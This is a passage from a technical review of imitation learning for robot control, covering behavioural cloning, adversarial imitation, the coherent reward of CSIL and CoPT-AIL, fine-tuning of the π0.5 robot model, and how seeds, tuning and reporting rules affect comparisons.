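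Annealing limits the problem as well. With the half-life of ten rounds that Jena and colleagues used, the cloning weights add up to about 15 over all of training. The annealed loss therefore adds no more to the regret bound than 15 completely failed rounds would if demonstrations are unlimited, or 30 if they are few. Divided by a large $K$, that is negligible. This calculation bounds only the long-run harm from the cloning loss and gives no reason to expect faster training. It also doesn't apply to a torque policy whose bell curve keeps narrowing, because the ratio then has no upper limit.

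### A clone as the reference policy

The clone can also enter through the KL penalty, and here a theorem does apply. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* allows any known reference policy and mentions a cloned one as an option. Its fast rate applies only to the regularised gap, but the definitions give a simple bound on the ordinary one. Let $\tau$ be the strength of the KL penalty, $c$ the strength of the reward penalty and $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the KL divergence from the expert to the reference policy, summed over an expert run. With rewards between −1 and 1, a regularised gap of $\epsilon$ implies

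$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\bar\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon+\tau D_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{cH}{2}$$

for the mixed policy $\bar\pi$ and every reward $r$ in the class.

A better clone reduces the middle term. With $\tau=0.01$ and runs of 1,000 steps, that term is about 1.1 for a clone that picks the right one of two actions 90% of the time, and 6.9 for a uniform reference policy. If the clone assigns zero probability to an action that the expert sometimes takes, $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

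Reducing the ordinary gap to a small target requires shrinking $\tau$ and $c$ along with it, which increases the required numbers of runs and demonstrations. By this bound, the requirement returns to order $1/\epsilon^2$, the same as for the unregularised algorithms. The clone still helps by a constant factor. A $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ 6.6 times smaller permits a $\tau$ 6.6 times larger, which reduces the $\tau$-dependent part of the practice requirement by the same factor.

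## Deriving the reward from the cloned policy

A cloned policy can also supply the reward. It gives every action a probability, and those probabilities are enough to define a reward under which the policy is already optimal. Fine-tuning then starts with this reward, and no discriminator has to learn from scratch. IQ-Learn (Garg et al., 2021) did part of this by training one function for both policy and reward.

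### One function for policy and reward

IQ-Learn trains a single function $Q(s,a)$ and computes the policy and the reward from it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $p$ is a fixed prior policy, usually uniform, and

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$$

The first formula is the KL-regularised update with $p$ as the old policy. $V(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is also the best return available from state $s$ after subtracting the KL penalties. The second formula rearranges the usual rule that $Q$ equals the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

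Every $Q$ comes with its own best policy, so the game between policy and reward becomes a single maximisation over $Q$. The expert's lead over the learner is the expert's total reward minus $V(s_0)$, the learner's penalised return. Along the expert's runs, the differences $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ add up to $V(s_0)$, and the lead simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

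This is the cloning objective, apart from its scale, a constant and the discounting of later steps. IQ-Learn differs from cloning because its full objective also penalises large rewards. The reward formula contains the value of the next state, so the penalty makes the result depend on how the environment behaves.

A single objective didn't end the instability, and the likely reason is $V$. With two actions it is a short sum, but with continuous torques it is the logarithm of an integral. Implementations estimate it with a separate policy network, using

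$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[Q(s,a)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

$V(s_0)$ is subtracted in the expert's lead, so training maximises over $Q$ while minimising over the policy, which makes it a two-player game again.

Watson and colleagues found that IQ-Learn performed poorly on simulated-hand tasks with 27-dimensional actions. They traced this partly to unstable reward and critic values for the expert's data during training. The policy also fit the expert's actions poorly, even though cloning is part of the objective.

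### The coherent reward

Watson and colleagues first clone the expert's policy, then compute a reward from the clone, and finally run ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward.

Write $q$ for the clone. Inverting the KL-regularised update gives $Q(s,a)=\tau\log(q/p)+V(s)$, and $Q$ also equals $r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\tau\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)-V(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

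The right-hand side is the reward $r$ shaped with $V$ as the state potential, so it has the same optimal policy as $r$. The left-hand side depends only on the clone and the prior. Watson and colleagues call the left-hand side the coherent reward, and their method coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL).

This derivation assumes that $q$ is exactly the best KL-regularised policy for the true reward, which a clone of a few demonstrations won't be. That the clone is optimal for its own coherent reward needs no such assumption. Suppose that every state has a value of zero under that reward. Then $Q$ is just the reward, and

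$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}=\tau\log\sum_a q(a\mid s)=0$$

which agrees with the starting assumption. The update then gives $p\times q/p=q$, the clone itself. The same calculation works for a terrible clone, so coherence by itself is no evidence that the reward is any good.

In the two-action example, with a uniform prior and $\tau=1$, the numbers are as follows.

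| | Expert's action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Clone's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coherent reward | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| Probability after an update at $\tau=1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after an update at $\tau=0.5$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An update at the original temperature returns the cloned policy unchanged, so it cannot improve on it. CSIL therefore fine-tunes at a lower temperature, $\beta$. Halving the temperature squares the odds of one action over another, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1.

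The lower temperature sharpens the clone's existing preferences, and it also means the coherent reward can correct the drift that cloning suffers from. At $\beta=\tau$, every state has a value of zero, so the robot gains nothing by returning to familiar states after a slip. At $\beta=0.5$, the state in the table is worth about 0.25 per step, or 25 over a long run with $\gamma=0.99$. An unfamiliar state where the reward is always zero still has a value of zero, so an action that leads back to the demonstrations now has a higher value than one that doesn't.

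The method could also beat the expert in an ideal case, where the clone exactly matches a deliberately random expert in every state. Shaping would then preserve the best policy at the lower temperature too, so fine-tuning would find the policy the expert would have followed with less randomness. That policy's return under the true reward would be at least as high as the expert's.

### States outside the demonstrations

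The reward pulls the agent back towards the demonstrations only if it is close to zero in unfamiliar states. The coherent reward is zero wherever the clone's action probabilities equal the prior's, so the clone has to revert to the prior in states far from its training data.

Ordinary policy networks don't do this. Their predictions outside the data are arbitrary, and Watson and colleagues show that they typically collapse to the limits of the action range. Suppose the cloned Hopper is lying on the floor, a state it never saw in training, and the network predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 for each of its three torques. If torques range from −1 to 1, the density at the centre of each Gaussian is about 16 times that of the uniform prior. Applying the central torques therefore earns a reward of $3\ln 16\approx 8.3$ per step, the same as walking would earn if the network's predictions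 were equally confident there. Reinforcement learning with this reward would not favour getting the robot back on its feet over leaving it on the floor.

Watson and colleagues change the last part of the network to prevent this. The state passes through a wide layer of periodic functions with random frequencies. Each torque is a weighted sum of these functions' outputs, squashed into the allowed range. The weights have a normal distribution rather than fixed values, so the policy gives a spread of possible torques for each state.

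Before training, this produces roughly the same spread of torques in every state. Training shifts the weights so that the waves add up to the expert's torques in the recorded states. In a very different state, the waves line up differently and their learned contributions mostly cancel, so the prediction returns to roughly its original spread. A penalty during cloning also keeps the weights near their starting distribution.

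Watson and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that cloning with a penalty of strength $(\tau-\beta)/\tau$ gives a lower bound on the objective that the reward player maximises in a KL-regularised version of the imitation game. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the strength is 0.5. Improving the regularised clone therefore raises the lower bound, but doesn't necessarily solve the game.

The return to the prior is only approximate, because the layers before the waves could still map an unfamiliar state close to a familiar one, which would make the clone overconfident there. *Sample-Efficient Online Imitation Learning using Pretrained Behavioural Cloning Policies* (Watson and Peters) found that the same change also reduced arbitrary behaviour in two more expressive kinds of policy, normalising flows and diffusion models. However, the coherent reward needs the log-probability of each action,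 which normalising flows provide but standard diffusion models do not.

### What the fixed reward achieved

The cleanest test uses two small tabular environments with known dynamics, so network errors cannot affect the results. Watson and colleagues trained every method without wind, then tested the policies with and without random gusts. One environment has several goals and many starting states, and the other has one start, one goal and a forbidden state with a large penalty.

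| Method | Several goals | Several goals, wind | One goal | One goal, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.266 | 0.123 | 1.237 | 0.052 |
| Cloning | 0.200 | 0.086 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| GAIL | 0.253 | 0.105 | 1.237 | 0.043 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.244 | 0.104 | 1.237 | 0.002 |
| CSIL | 0.257 | 0.107 | 1.237 | 0.044 |

The last column shows the benefit best. Cloning matches the expert in still air, but gusts push it into states missing from the expert's demonstrations, and it loses almost all of its performance. CSIL recovers most of the loss with a reward computed entirely from the same clone. GAIL does about as well, so CSIL's advantage here is simplicity rather than a better policy.

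The larger experiments used ten seeds and between 1 and 30 demonstrations. On the Gym robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), CSIL came close to the best competing method throughout. On two Adroit tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with the 27-dimensional hand, it matched or beat cloning, while the adversarial methods struggled. It also needed less practice than a reinforcement-learning method that had the demonstrations and the true reward. When the methods had to learn the Gym tasks from a fixed set of other recordings instead of practice, none solved them from a few demonstrations, and CSIL did reasonably well only with more.

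The robomimic tasks are harder because the demonstrations come from people of mixed skill and the objects start in random positions. The three tasks are lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg (NutAssemblySquare). Given the positions of all objects, CSIL solved all three reasonably well with up to 200 demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic struggled on the harder ones.

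These tasks end on success, so with positive rewards the robot collects more reward by never finishing. Watson and colleagues subtract an upper bound on the coherent reward to make the reward negative at every step. They also tried replacing the coherent reward with a constant negative one. The coherent reward did as well or better, with the clearest advantage when demonstrations were few. So when demonstrations were plentiful, some of the improvement probably came from the penalty on each step and the signal that the task was over.

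CSIL still needed several additions to work with neural networks.

- In theory, the log-ratio is also the critic. In practice that critic wasn't flexible enough, so Watson and colleagues train a separate one on the demonstrations before fine-tuning. They also penalise its slope at the expert's actions, so that it doesn't immediately push the policy away from them.
- During fine-tuning, the KL penalty towards the clone described earlier replaces the uniform prior. This changes the arithmetic of the two-action example. An update at $\beta=1$ now multiplies the clone's 9 to 1 odds by another 9, so the policy gets sharper even without a lower temperature.
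- An optional refinement lowers the reward on the learner's own data and raises it on the expert's. It removes false rewards in unfamiliar states, but it also brings back a mild form of the adversarial game.

With camera images as input, CSIL solved the cube and can tasks but failed on the square nut task, where the clone also failed. On some simpler control tasks, however, CSIL succeeded from a single demonstration even though the clone was ineffective. Watson and colleagues say they can't yet predict when a clone is good enough to serve as a reward.

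A fixed coherent reward can correct drift away from the demonstrations, but a consistent error in the clone becomes part of the reward. In the torque game, if the clone applies $b$ instead of the correct 0, the coherent reward is highest at $b$, and fine-tuning only makes the policy apply $b$ more consistently. An adversarial reward could cancel the error because its training keeps comparing the learner with the expert.

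### Continuing the game from a better first reward

Xu and colleagues keep that comparison in their algorithm, CoPT-AIL. It starts with a separate reward equal to the clone's log-probability of each action, $r_1(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)$, and then runs adversarial imitation as usual. The policy and the reward can then change independently. The idealised algorithm differs from clone-then-fine-tune only in this starting reward. OLLIE also prepares a starting reward, but it was designed for settings with a second dataset of imperfect runs, a dataset CoPT-AIL doesn't need.

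The log-probability is the coherent reward with $\tau=1$ and a uniform prior, apart from a constant. Xu and colleagues use it to shrink the reward error in Proposition 1, the mismatch between the expert's lead over the clone under the true reward and under the first one. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it leaves the lead unchanged. They can therefore replace the true reward with $\log\pi_E$, which is a shaped version of it if the expert is optimal for an entropy-regularised objective. The mismatch becomes

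$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}\,\|\,\pi_E)\Big]$$

The first sum covers the expert's runs and the second covers the clone's. If, in every state, the expert takes the right one of two actions 99% of the time and the clone does so 90% of the time, the two divergences are 0.07 and 0.14 per step. Over 1,000 steps the mismatch is about 216, compared with a maximum of 2,000 for an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1.

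Their Theorem 1 bounds this mismatch and the overall imitation gap. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $N$ demonstrations and $K$ rounds, and without constants and logarithms, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{C\,SA\,H^2}{KN}+\sqrt{\frac{SA\,H^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{SA\,H^4}{KN}}$$

The first term is the reward error, and the other two are the same as for a cloned policy with a random reward. Most of the improvement in this bound therefore comes from cloning the policy. Shani and colleagues' algorithm, which uses no pretraining, has a term $\sqrt{H^4/K}$ where this bound has $\sqrt{SA\,H^4/(KN)}$. With 200 state-action pairs and 2,000 demonstrations, the pretrained version needs a tenth as many rounds to bring that term down to a given size.

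By contrast, preparing the reward can improve only the first term. For rewards between 0 and 1, that term was already at most $2H/K$, which is 4 points of return in the earlier example of 1,000 steps and 500 rounds. The new bound is smaller than $2H/K$ only if $N$ exceeds about $C\,SA\,H/2$. With 200 state-action pairs and 1,000 steps, that is 100,000 demonstrations even when $C=1$.

The experiments show the opposite pattern. In the earlier comparison of cloned starts, nearly all of the gain came from the cloned reward, most clearly on Walker Stand and Walker Walk. The theorem identifies a quantity that a good first reward reduces, but it doesn't explain why the effect is so large. Networks with rewards far outside the range from 0 to 1 may account for part of the difference.

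The theorem also requires a smoothed clone, because cloning by simple counting gives an unrecorded action a probability of 0 and therefore a reward of minus infinity. Adding one to every count, as in the earlier posterior estimate, avoids this. Even then, the first reward is negative and lies outside the range that one step of the proof assumes. This gap in the proof looks easy to fix, because a bounded reward in a single round adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

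### How large C can be

The constant $C$ is the largest ratio of the clone's state visits to the expert's, over all states $s$ and steps $h$:

$$C=\max_{s,h}\frac{d_h^{\mathrm{BC}}(s)}{d_h^{E}(s)}$$

$C$ equals 1 if the clone and the expert visit the same states equally often. If the cloned Hopper is on the floor at some step in 10% of its runs and the expert in 0.01%, $C$ is at least 1,000. If the expert never falls, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

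The theorem's assumptions rule out an infinite ratio, because an entropy-regularised expert gives every action some probability and so occasionally reaches every state that the clone can reach. But the ratio can still be enormous. If the expert picks the wrong action 1% of the time and the clone 10%, a state that takes three wrong actions in a row to reach is 1,000 times as common for the clone, and one that takes ten is ten billion times as common.

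This is another form of cloning's compounding error. Xu and colleagues argue that compounding errors don't seriously harm the first reward, because they arise when the policy acts over many steps, whereas the reward scores one state-action pair at a time. That is reasonable near the demonstrations, but the second sum in the mismatch is over the clone's own runs, which include states where the clone had no data. The proof uses $C$ to convert errors on the expert's states into errors on the clone's states.

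A huge $C$ makes the guarantee useless, but it doesn't mean the reward is bad. A smoothed clone gives every action nearly the same log-probability in states absent from its training data, so the reward there is more uninformative than misleading. A neural network may instead assign high probability to the wrong actions in those states, a problem that CSIL's periodic layer addresses.

Xu and colleagues also compared CoPT-AIL with six other methods on the same eight DMControl benchmark tasks. The other methods were cloning, IQ-Learn, PPIL, HyPE, OLLIE and FILTER, an adversarial method that resets the learner to states from the demonstrations. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best of them on every task, and it came close to the expert with much less practice on Cartpole Swingup, Hopper Hop, Hopper Stand and Finger Spin. OLLIE had to run without its additional dataset, as its designers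 recommend for this setting, so the comparison doesn't show how well it performs with one.

The comparison omits CSIL, the most similar method. The two methods start from nearly the same reward, so a direct test would show whether continuing the game is worth its instability.

### Fine-tuning a large robot model

The largest test of the coherent reward so far uses π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 by behavioural cloning on 200 demonstrations for each of six simulated tasks, then froze it. Updating its billions of parameters by reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller policy alongside it.

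The small policy is also cloned from the demonstrations, and the coherent reward comes from it rather than from π0.5. At each step the robot executes the average of the two policies' actions. Scherer and colleagues first had the small policy learn a correction to π0.5's actions, but the resulting reward was poor. They suspect that such a policy models π0.5's errors instead of the expert's behaviour, which makes it hard to tell expert actions from others.

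The small policy has its own image network. Scherer's earlier bachelor's thesis, *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning for Vision-Language-Action models* (2025), instead used the internal features of a related robot model as input. The policy's uncertainty estimates collapsed, and the coherent reward stopped working because it depends on the clone being uncertain in unfamiliar states.

Scherer and colleagues also improved CSIL itself, mainly with a better-normalised critic trained four times per step and a larger image network for each camera. Without π0.5, these changes raised success on the image-based square-nut task by around 30%. The earlier failure on this task was therefore at least partly due to implementation, although success was still about 10% lower than for the version that is given the object positions.

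The table gives median success rates over five seeds. The method in the third column has the same small policy, pretraining and KL penalty as the coherent version, but its reward is −1 per step until success. ResFit is a published method that uses reinforcement learning to train a correction to a frozen policy, also with a simple success signal.

| Task | π0.5 | Reward of −1 per step | Coherent reward | ResFit | π0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations |
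|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 82% | 96% | 96% | not tested |
| Coffee | 78% | 5% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 10% | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Threading | 14% | 0% | 92% | 0% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 0% | 27% | 0% | 54% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 12% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The third and fourth columns are the best evidence for the coherent reward, because only the reward differs between them. With the constant reward, fine-tuning destroyed most or all of π0.5's skill on every task except Square. With the coherent reward, no task's median fell below π0.5's, and the learning curves show no early drop. Threading improved most. π0.5 usually failed at this task because its movements varied too much just before the insertion, and fine-tuning taught the robot to line up first.

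ResFit did better on Coffee and Mug Cleanup, so a learned reward isn't always necessary. But ResFit was much less reliable. On Threading, its median was zero even though its upper quartile was 96%. On Nut Assembly, more demonstrations worked better than any kind of fine-tuning.

In the abstract they submitted to ICML 2026, Scherer and colleagues claim improvement on all six tasks and at least 90% success on five. The full paper's results support each claim, but in different sets of runs. With five seeds, median success improves on all six tasks but reaches 90% on only four. In an earlier set with three seeds, five tasks reach at least 90%, but Nut Assembly stays at 22%. Even with five seeds, the improvement on Nut Assembly is within the spread of the runs.

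Some of the improvement also came before any reinforcement learning. In the three-seed results, averaging π0.5 with an untuned small clone raised the Coffee score from 78% to 96%, the same score reached after fine-tuning with the coherent reward. On Square, Mug Cleanup and Threading, the averaged policy did much worse before fine-tuning than after, so the improvement on those tasks did come from fine-tuning.

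The method still uses some task signal. Every step has a negative reward and a run ends on success, so the method depends on the simulator to detect when the task is done. A robot in a laboratory would need another way to detect this. Scherer and colleagues add that the method reinforces whatever the demonstrations contain, including a human operator's hesitation, and that its advantage shrinks when there are too few demonstrations to train a decent clone.

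## Testing whether the combination helped

If a clone already matches the expert, fine-tuning has little room to improve it and can make it worse, so it makes sense to measure how far the clone falls short of the expert before training a reward.

### Whether there is anything to gain

Foster and colleagues give the best theoretical reason to stop at cloning. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the set $\Pi$ of candidate policies includes the expert's, and the return of a run lies between 0 and $R$. With $n$ demonstrations, cloning with the log loss then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

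$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of a run matters only through its effect on $R$ and the size of $\Pi$. The proof avoids compounding errors by counting whole runs instead of steps. The clone and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same in the clone's runs as in the expert's. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$.

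The bound is useless with few demonstrations. Even with two candidate policies and 95% confidence, it takes at least 36 demonstrations for the bound to drop below $R$. If the expert acts partly at random, the gap shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound also weakens if no candidate policy matches the expert. In one experiment, a language model had to close sequences of brackets, and the clone did worse on longer sequences because these required a more complex policy.

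Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order $H/n$ on every task with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, even with knowledge of how the environment behaves. Practice can still help on a particular task, and they cite other work with better guarantees for learners that practise without the expert. But when demonstrations are plentiful, cloning alone leaves only a small gap for the combination to close.

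If the learner cannot practise, there may be no distinct second method to combine with cloning. Watson and colleagues note that methods such as IQ-Learn become a form of regularised cloning when they train on the demonstrations alone. Adding a second dataset of other recordings can prevent this.

Benchmarks often make cloning look worse than it would be in practice. Many papers, including the original GAIL paper, keep only some of the state-action pairs in each recording to make the task harder for cloning. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) see little practical justification for this. They used complete recordings, 11 per walking robot and 20 per simulated-hand task, and cloning came close to the expert or beat it on almost all nine tasks. They used the true return to choose the settings and the stopping point, but the result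 is still a good reason to clone the full recordings first.

### A fair comparison

The comparison needs cloning alone, adversarial training from random weights, and the combination. Running the combination with an uninformative reward, such as a constant or the output of an untrained discriminator, can also show whether the learned reward contributes anything. Such a reward ruined most of the clones in Scherer and colleagues' robot experiments, but Jena and colleagues paired one with a cloning loss and still beat plain cloning.

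Every method should get the same demonstrations. If cloning needs some of them for validation, a simple fix is to use those to find a good stopping point and then retrain on the full set. The count of environment steps should include those used to warm up the discriminator and critic, and those used for tuning. Trying 25 configurations for a million steps each takes 25 million steps, as many as Ho and Ermon's whole GAIL run on Hopper.

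Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. If 5% of random configurations work well, someone who tries 5 has a 23% chance of finding a good one, and someone who tries 50 has a 92% chance. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) gives its own method and the baselines the same 1,000 random configurations per environment. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) instead estimates how good the best model would be after a fixed number of random tries. This shows how much tuning a method needs, which matters because a combination usually has more settings than either of its parts.

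The first evaluation should come before the first update, with several more soon after it. Hussenot and colleagues evaluate each agent 20 times over a million steps, or about every 50,000 steps. Evaluations that far apart could miss a clone that collapses and recovers within 20,000 steps. All methods should use the same action noise during evaluation, since Orsini and colleagues found that removing it raises scores.

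### What to log

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Return in test runs | falls below the clone's after a few updates | untrained critic or reward |
| Log-likelihood of held-out expert actions | falls together with the return | the policy is losing what it cloned |
| KL divergence from the clone | stays near zero | flat reward, or too strong a penalty for leaving the clone |
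| Discriminator accuracy on held-out pairs | close to 50% or 100% | several, including a good policy |
| Critic values on expert pairs | swing widely or exceed the possible return | unstable reward or critic |

Held-out log loss is a useful guide to return during behavioural cloning. Foster and colleagues followed one training run on a simulated walker with 500 demonstrations, and held-out log loss tracked return closely. When they trained with squared error instead, some policies with nearly the same held-out error had very different returns.

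During fine-tuning, log-likelihood is harder to interpret because it also depends on the width of the policy's bell curve. If the policy's average torque is 0.1 away from a recorded torque, the log-likelihood is about 0.08 at a width of 0.05 and −46 at a width of 0.01. Logging the squared error of the average torque as well separates changes in accuracy from changes in width.

The KL divergence of the fine-tuned policy from the clone is most informative when measured separately on the expert's states and on the learner's own. A policy that has learned to correct drift should have changed mainly in states the expert rarely visits. If the policy has changed a lot in the expert's states and its return is lower, this suggests that fine-tuning is overwriting good behaviour.

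Discriminator accuracy near one half can mean that the policy imitates well or that the discriminator is weak. With equal numbers of expert and learner pairs, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each sums to 1. If the best classifier reaches only 55%, the distance is 0.1. In runs of exactly 1,000 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner then trails the expert by at most 100 points. If a weak classifier reaches 55%, the gap could be anything.

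To tell the two cases apart, one can freeze the policy, collect new runs and train a larger classifier from scratch, preferably on short histories instead of single moments. If the larger classifier easily separates held-out expert and learner data, the original discriminator was too weak. Testing the original discriminator on a policy known to be bad also helps. High accuracy is ambiguous too, because a discriminator can distinguish a good clone from the expert by slight noise in the clone's torques.

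The critic's values should be compared with the discounted sum of rewards that the learner goes on to collect, recomputed with the current discriminator. On expert state-action pairs, the critic estimates what the learner would collect if it took the expert's action once and then followed its own policy, so the expert's own total is only a rough guide. If the implementation caps the reward, the true values have an upper limit too. With a cap of 5 and $\gamma=0.99$, any value above 500 must be an error.

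### Choosing settings without the true reward

In a real imitation problem, practitioners don't have the true reward, so they can't use it to choose the learning rate, the cloning weight or the stopping point. Hussenot and colleagues tested several substitutes on cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL, which rewards the learner for staying close to the expert's state-action pairs. For each method and task, they trained 500 agents, with five seeds for each of 100 configurations. They then simulated a practitioner's choice by drawing 25 configurations, selecting one with a substitute measure and checking its true return, and repeated this 100 times.

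- **State divergence** worked best for all three methods. It measures how far the learner's states would have to move, on average, to match the expert's, after rescaling each coordinate. When it chose both the method and its settings, the average return was close to the expert's.
- **Action error**, the squared difference from the expert's actions in recorded states, did worse because it ignores where those actions lead. When used to choose between methods, it gave results similar to always choosing cloning, which minimises that same error. It is therefore a poor way to decide whether fine-tuning helped.
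- **Learned return** was usually worse still, because a higher total may only reflect a more lenient discriminator.
- **Novelty**, estimated from how badly a network trained on expert data predicts another network's output on the learner's data, worked well on the walking robots but less well with the simulated hand.

Using state divergence to choose the stopping point also helped in almost every case where there was room to improve. Holding out demonstrations to compute these measures made little difference, so when data are scarce it may be better to train on all the demonstrations. Computing state divergence requires runs in the environment and, for camera images, a way to turn each image into a short list of numbers. *RACE* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing a robot policy's checkpoint without test runs.

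Another option is to borrow settings from a task that has a reward. Hussenot and colleagues found that this worked less well than choosing them by state divergence, even when they tuned on all the other tasks in a benchmark. Performance dropped more for adversarial imitation than for cloning. When they chose settings on Hopper and used them on Ant, cloning scored 0.77 and adversarial imitation 0.12, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert 1.

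Tuning on the true return makes a method look better than it would be in practice. On the simulated-hand tasks, all three methods did much worse when their settings were chosen using a substitute measure. With the true return, cloning clearly beat the expert at turning a pen. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection process, since none of the methods is designed to beat the expert.

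Part of this advantage is luck. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluates each configuration ten times during training, with ten runs each time, and tunes for the highest average. If a policy never changed and its return varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 300, the best of its ten averages would still be about 146 points above its true mean. Fresh test runs remove this error, but not the advantage of tuning with a reward that a practitioner wouldn't have.

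### How reporting rules change the ranking

The following learning curves are invented. Each has ten evaluations, starting before the first update, and the expert's score is 1.

| Method | Scores over training | Final | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 0.8 throughout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Cloned start that collapses | 0.8, 0.2, then 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Cloned start that recovers | 0.8, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
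| Random start | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, then 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

The final score favours the two methods that reach the expert, the average favours cloning alone, and the best score hides the collapse completely.

Orsini and colleagues use average performance over training, which approximates the area under the learning curve. By this measure, a policy that never reaches the expert's level can score higher than one that reaches it slowly. Their finding that a cloned start adds little therefore applies to the whole of training, not just the final policy.

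Watson and colleagues take the 25th percentile across seeds at each evaluation and report its highest value during training. The percentile is high only if most seeds do well, but reporting its highest value is lenient. If the evaluations include the clone before fine-tuning, a method that starts from that clone can't score below it, however badly fine-tuning goes. Their method matched or beat cloning on the simulated-hand tasks, so this result is weaker evidence against unlearning than the same result would be with final scores.

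Watson and colleagues used ten seeds in most experiments, whereas Jena and colleagues used three, as did Xu and colleagues. Three seeds can easily fail to reveal that a method is unreliable. In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), GAIL ended with a poor policy in two of five seeds on Humanoid. If the true failure rate is 40%, all three seeds would succeed 22% of the time. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), a method reached the expert's level on Hopper with one seed and with three, but fell slightly short with five.

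The collapse that Jena and colleagues saw on Hopper in all three seeds is too consistent to be a fluke, but it doesn't establish that a cloned start always fails there. If the failure rate were only 37%, all three seeds would fail 5% of the time. Testing each seed 20 times doesn't make the estimate of that rate more precise, because all 20 runs use the same trained policy.

Jena and colleagues criticise *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* for reporting the best agent across seeds, although its learning curves do show the mean and spread across five seeds. If a method failed on 40% of seeds, a set of five runs would still have a 99% chance of including at least one good agent. When a cloned policy is fine-tuned, the most useful figures are probably the final score of every seed, the lowest score after fine-tuning began, and the number of steps until the policy's score stays above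 the clone's.

### Demonstrations from people

The best settings can also change when the demonstrations come from people, as Orsini and colleagues found on the two tasks with usable human data, door opening and hammering.

| | Trained agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Best discriminator input | usually states and actions | states only |
| Best regulariser | spectral normalisation among the best | a modified classification loss (PUGAIL) |

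One plausible cause of the differences is that people chose when to stop recording, whereas the learner's runs always lasted 200 steps, so the learner could not match the expert's states exactly. GAIL's reward never falls below zero, so it penalises these unavoidable mismatches less than AIRL's does. The learner may also have to make the same movement at a different speed, which could explain why ignoring the actions helped.

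People also pause to think. If a person usually waits in some state and only occasionally moves, a clone that always takes the most probable action will never leave that state. Removing action noise for evaluation helps when the demonstrations come from trained agents, but with human demonstrations it could make a usable clone appear to fail.

The true reward is a less reliable measure here too. The door task gives its highest reward for a fully open door, but a person might stop slightly earlier, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would get less than the highest reward. Some of the hammering demonstrations had low returns and may have been failures. State divergence has a similar problem. Hussenot and colleagues tested it only on demonstrations from trained agents, and if the recordings contain pauses and failed attempts, the policy that matches their states most closely may not be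 the best at the task.
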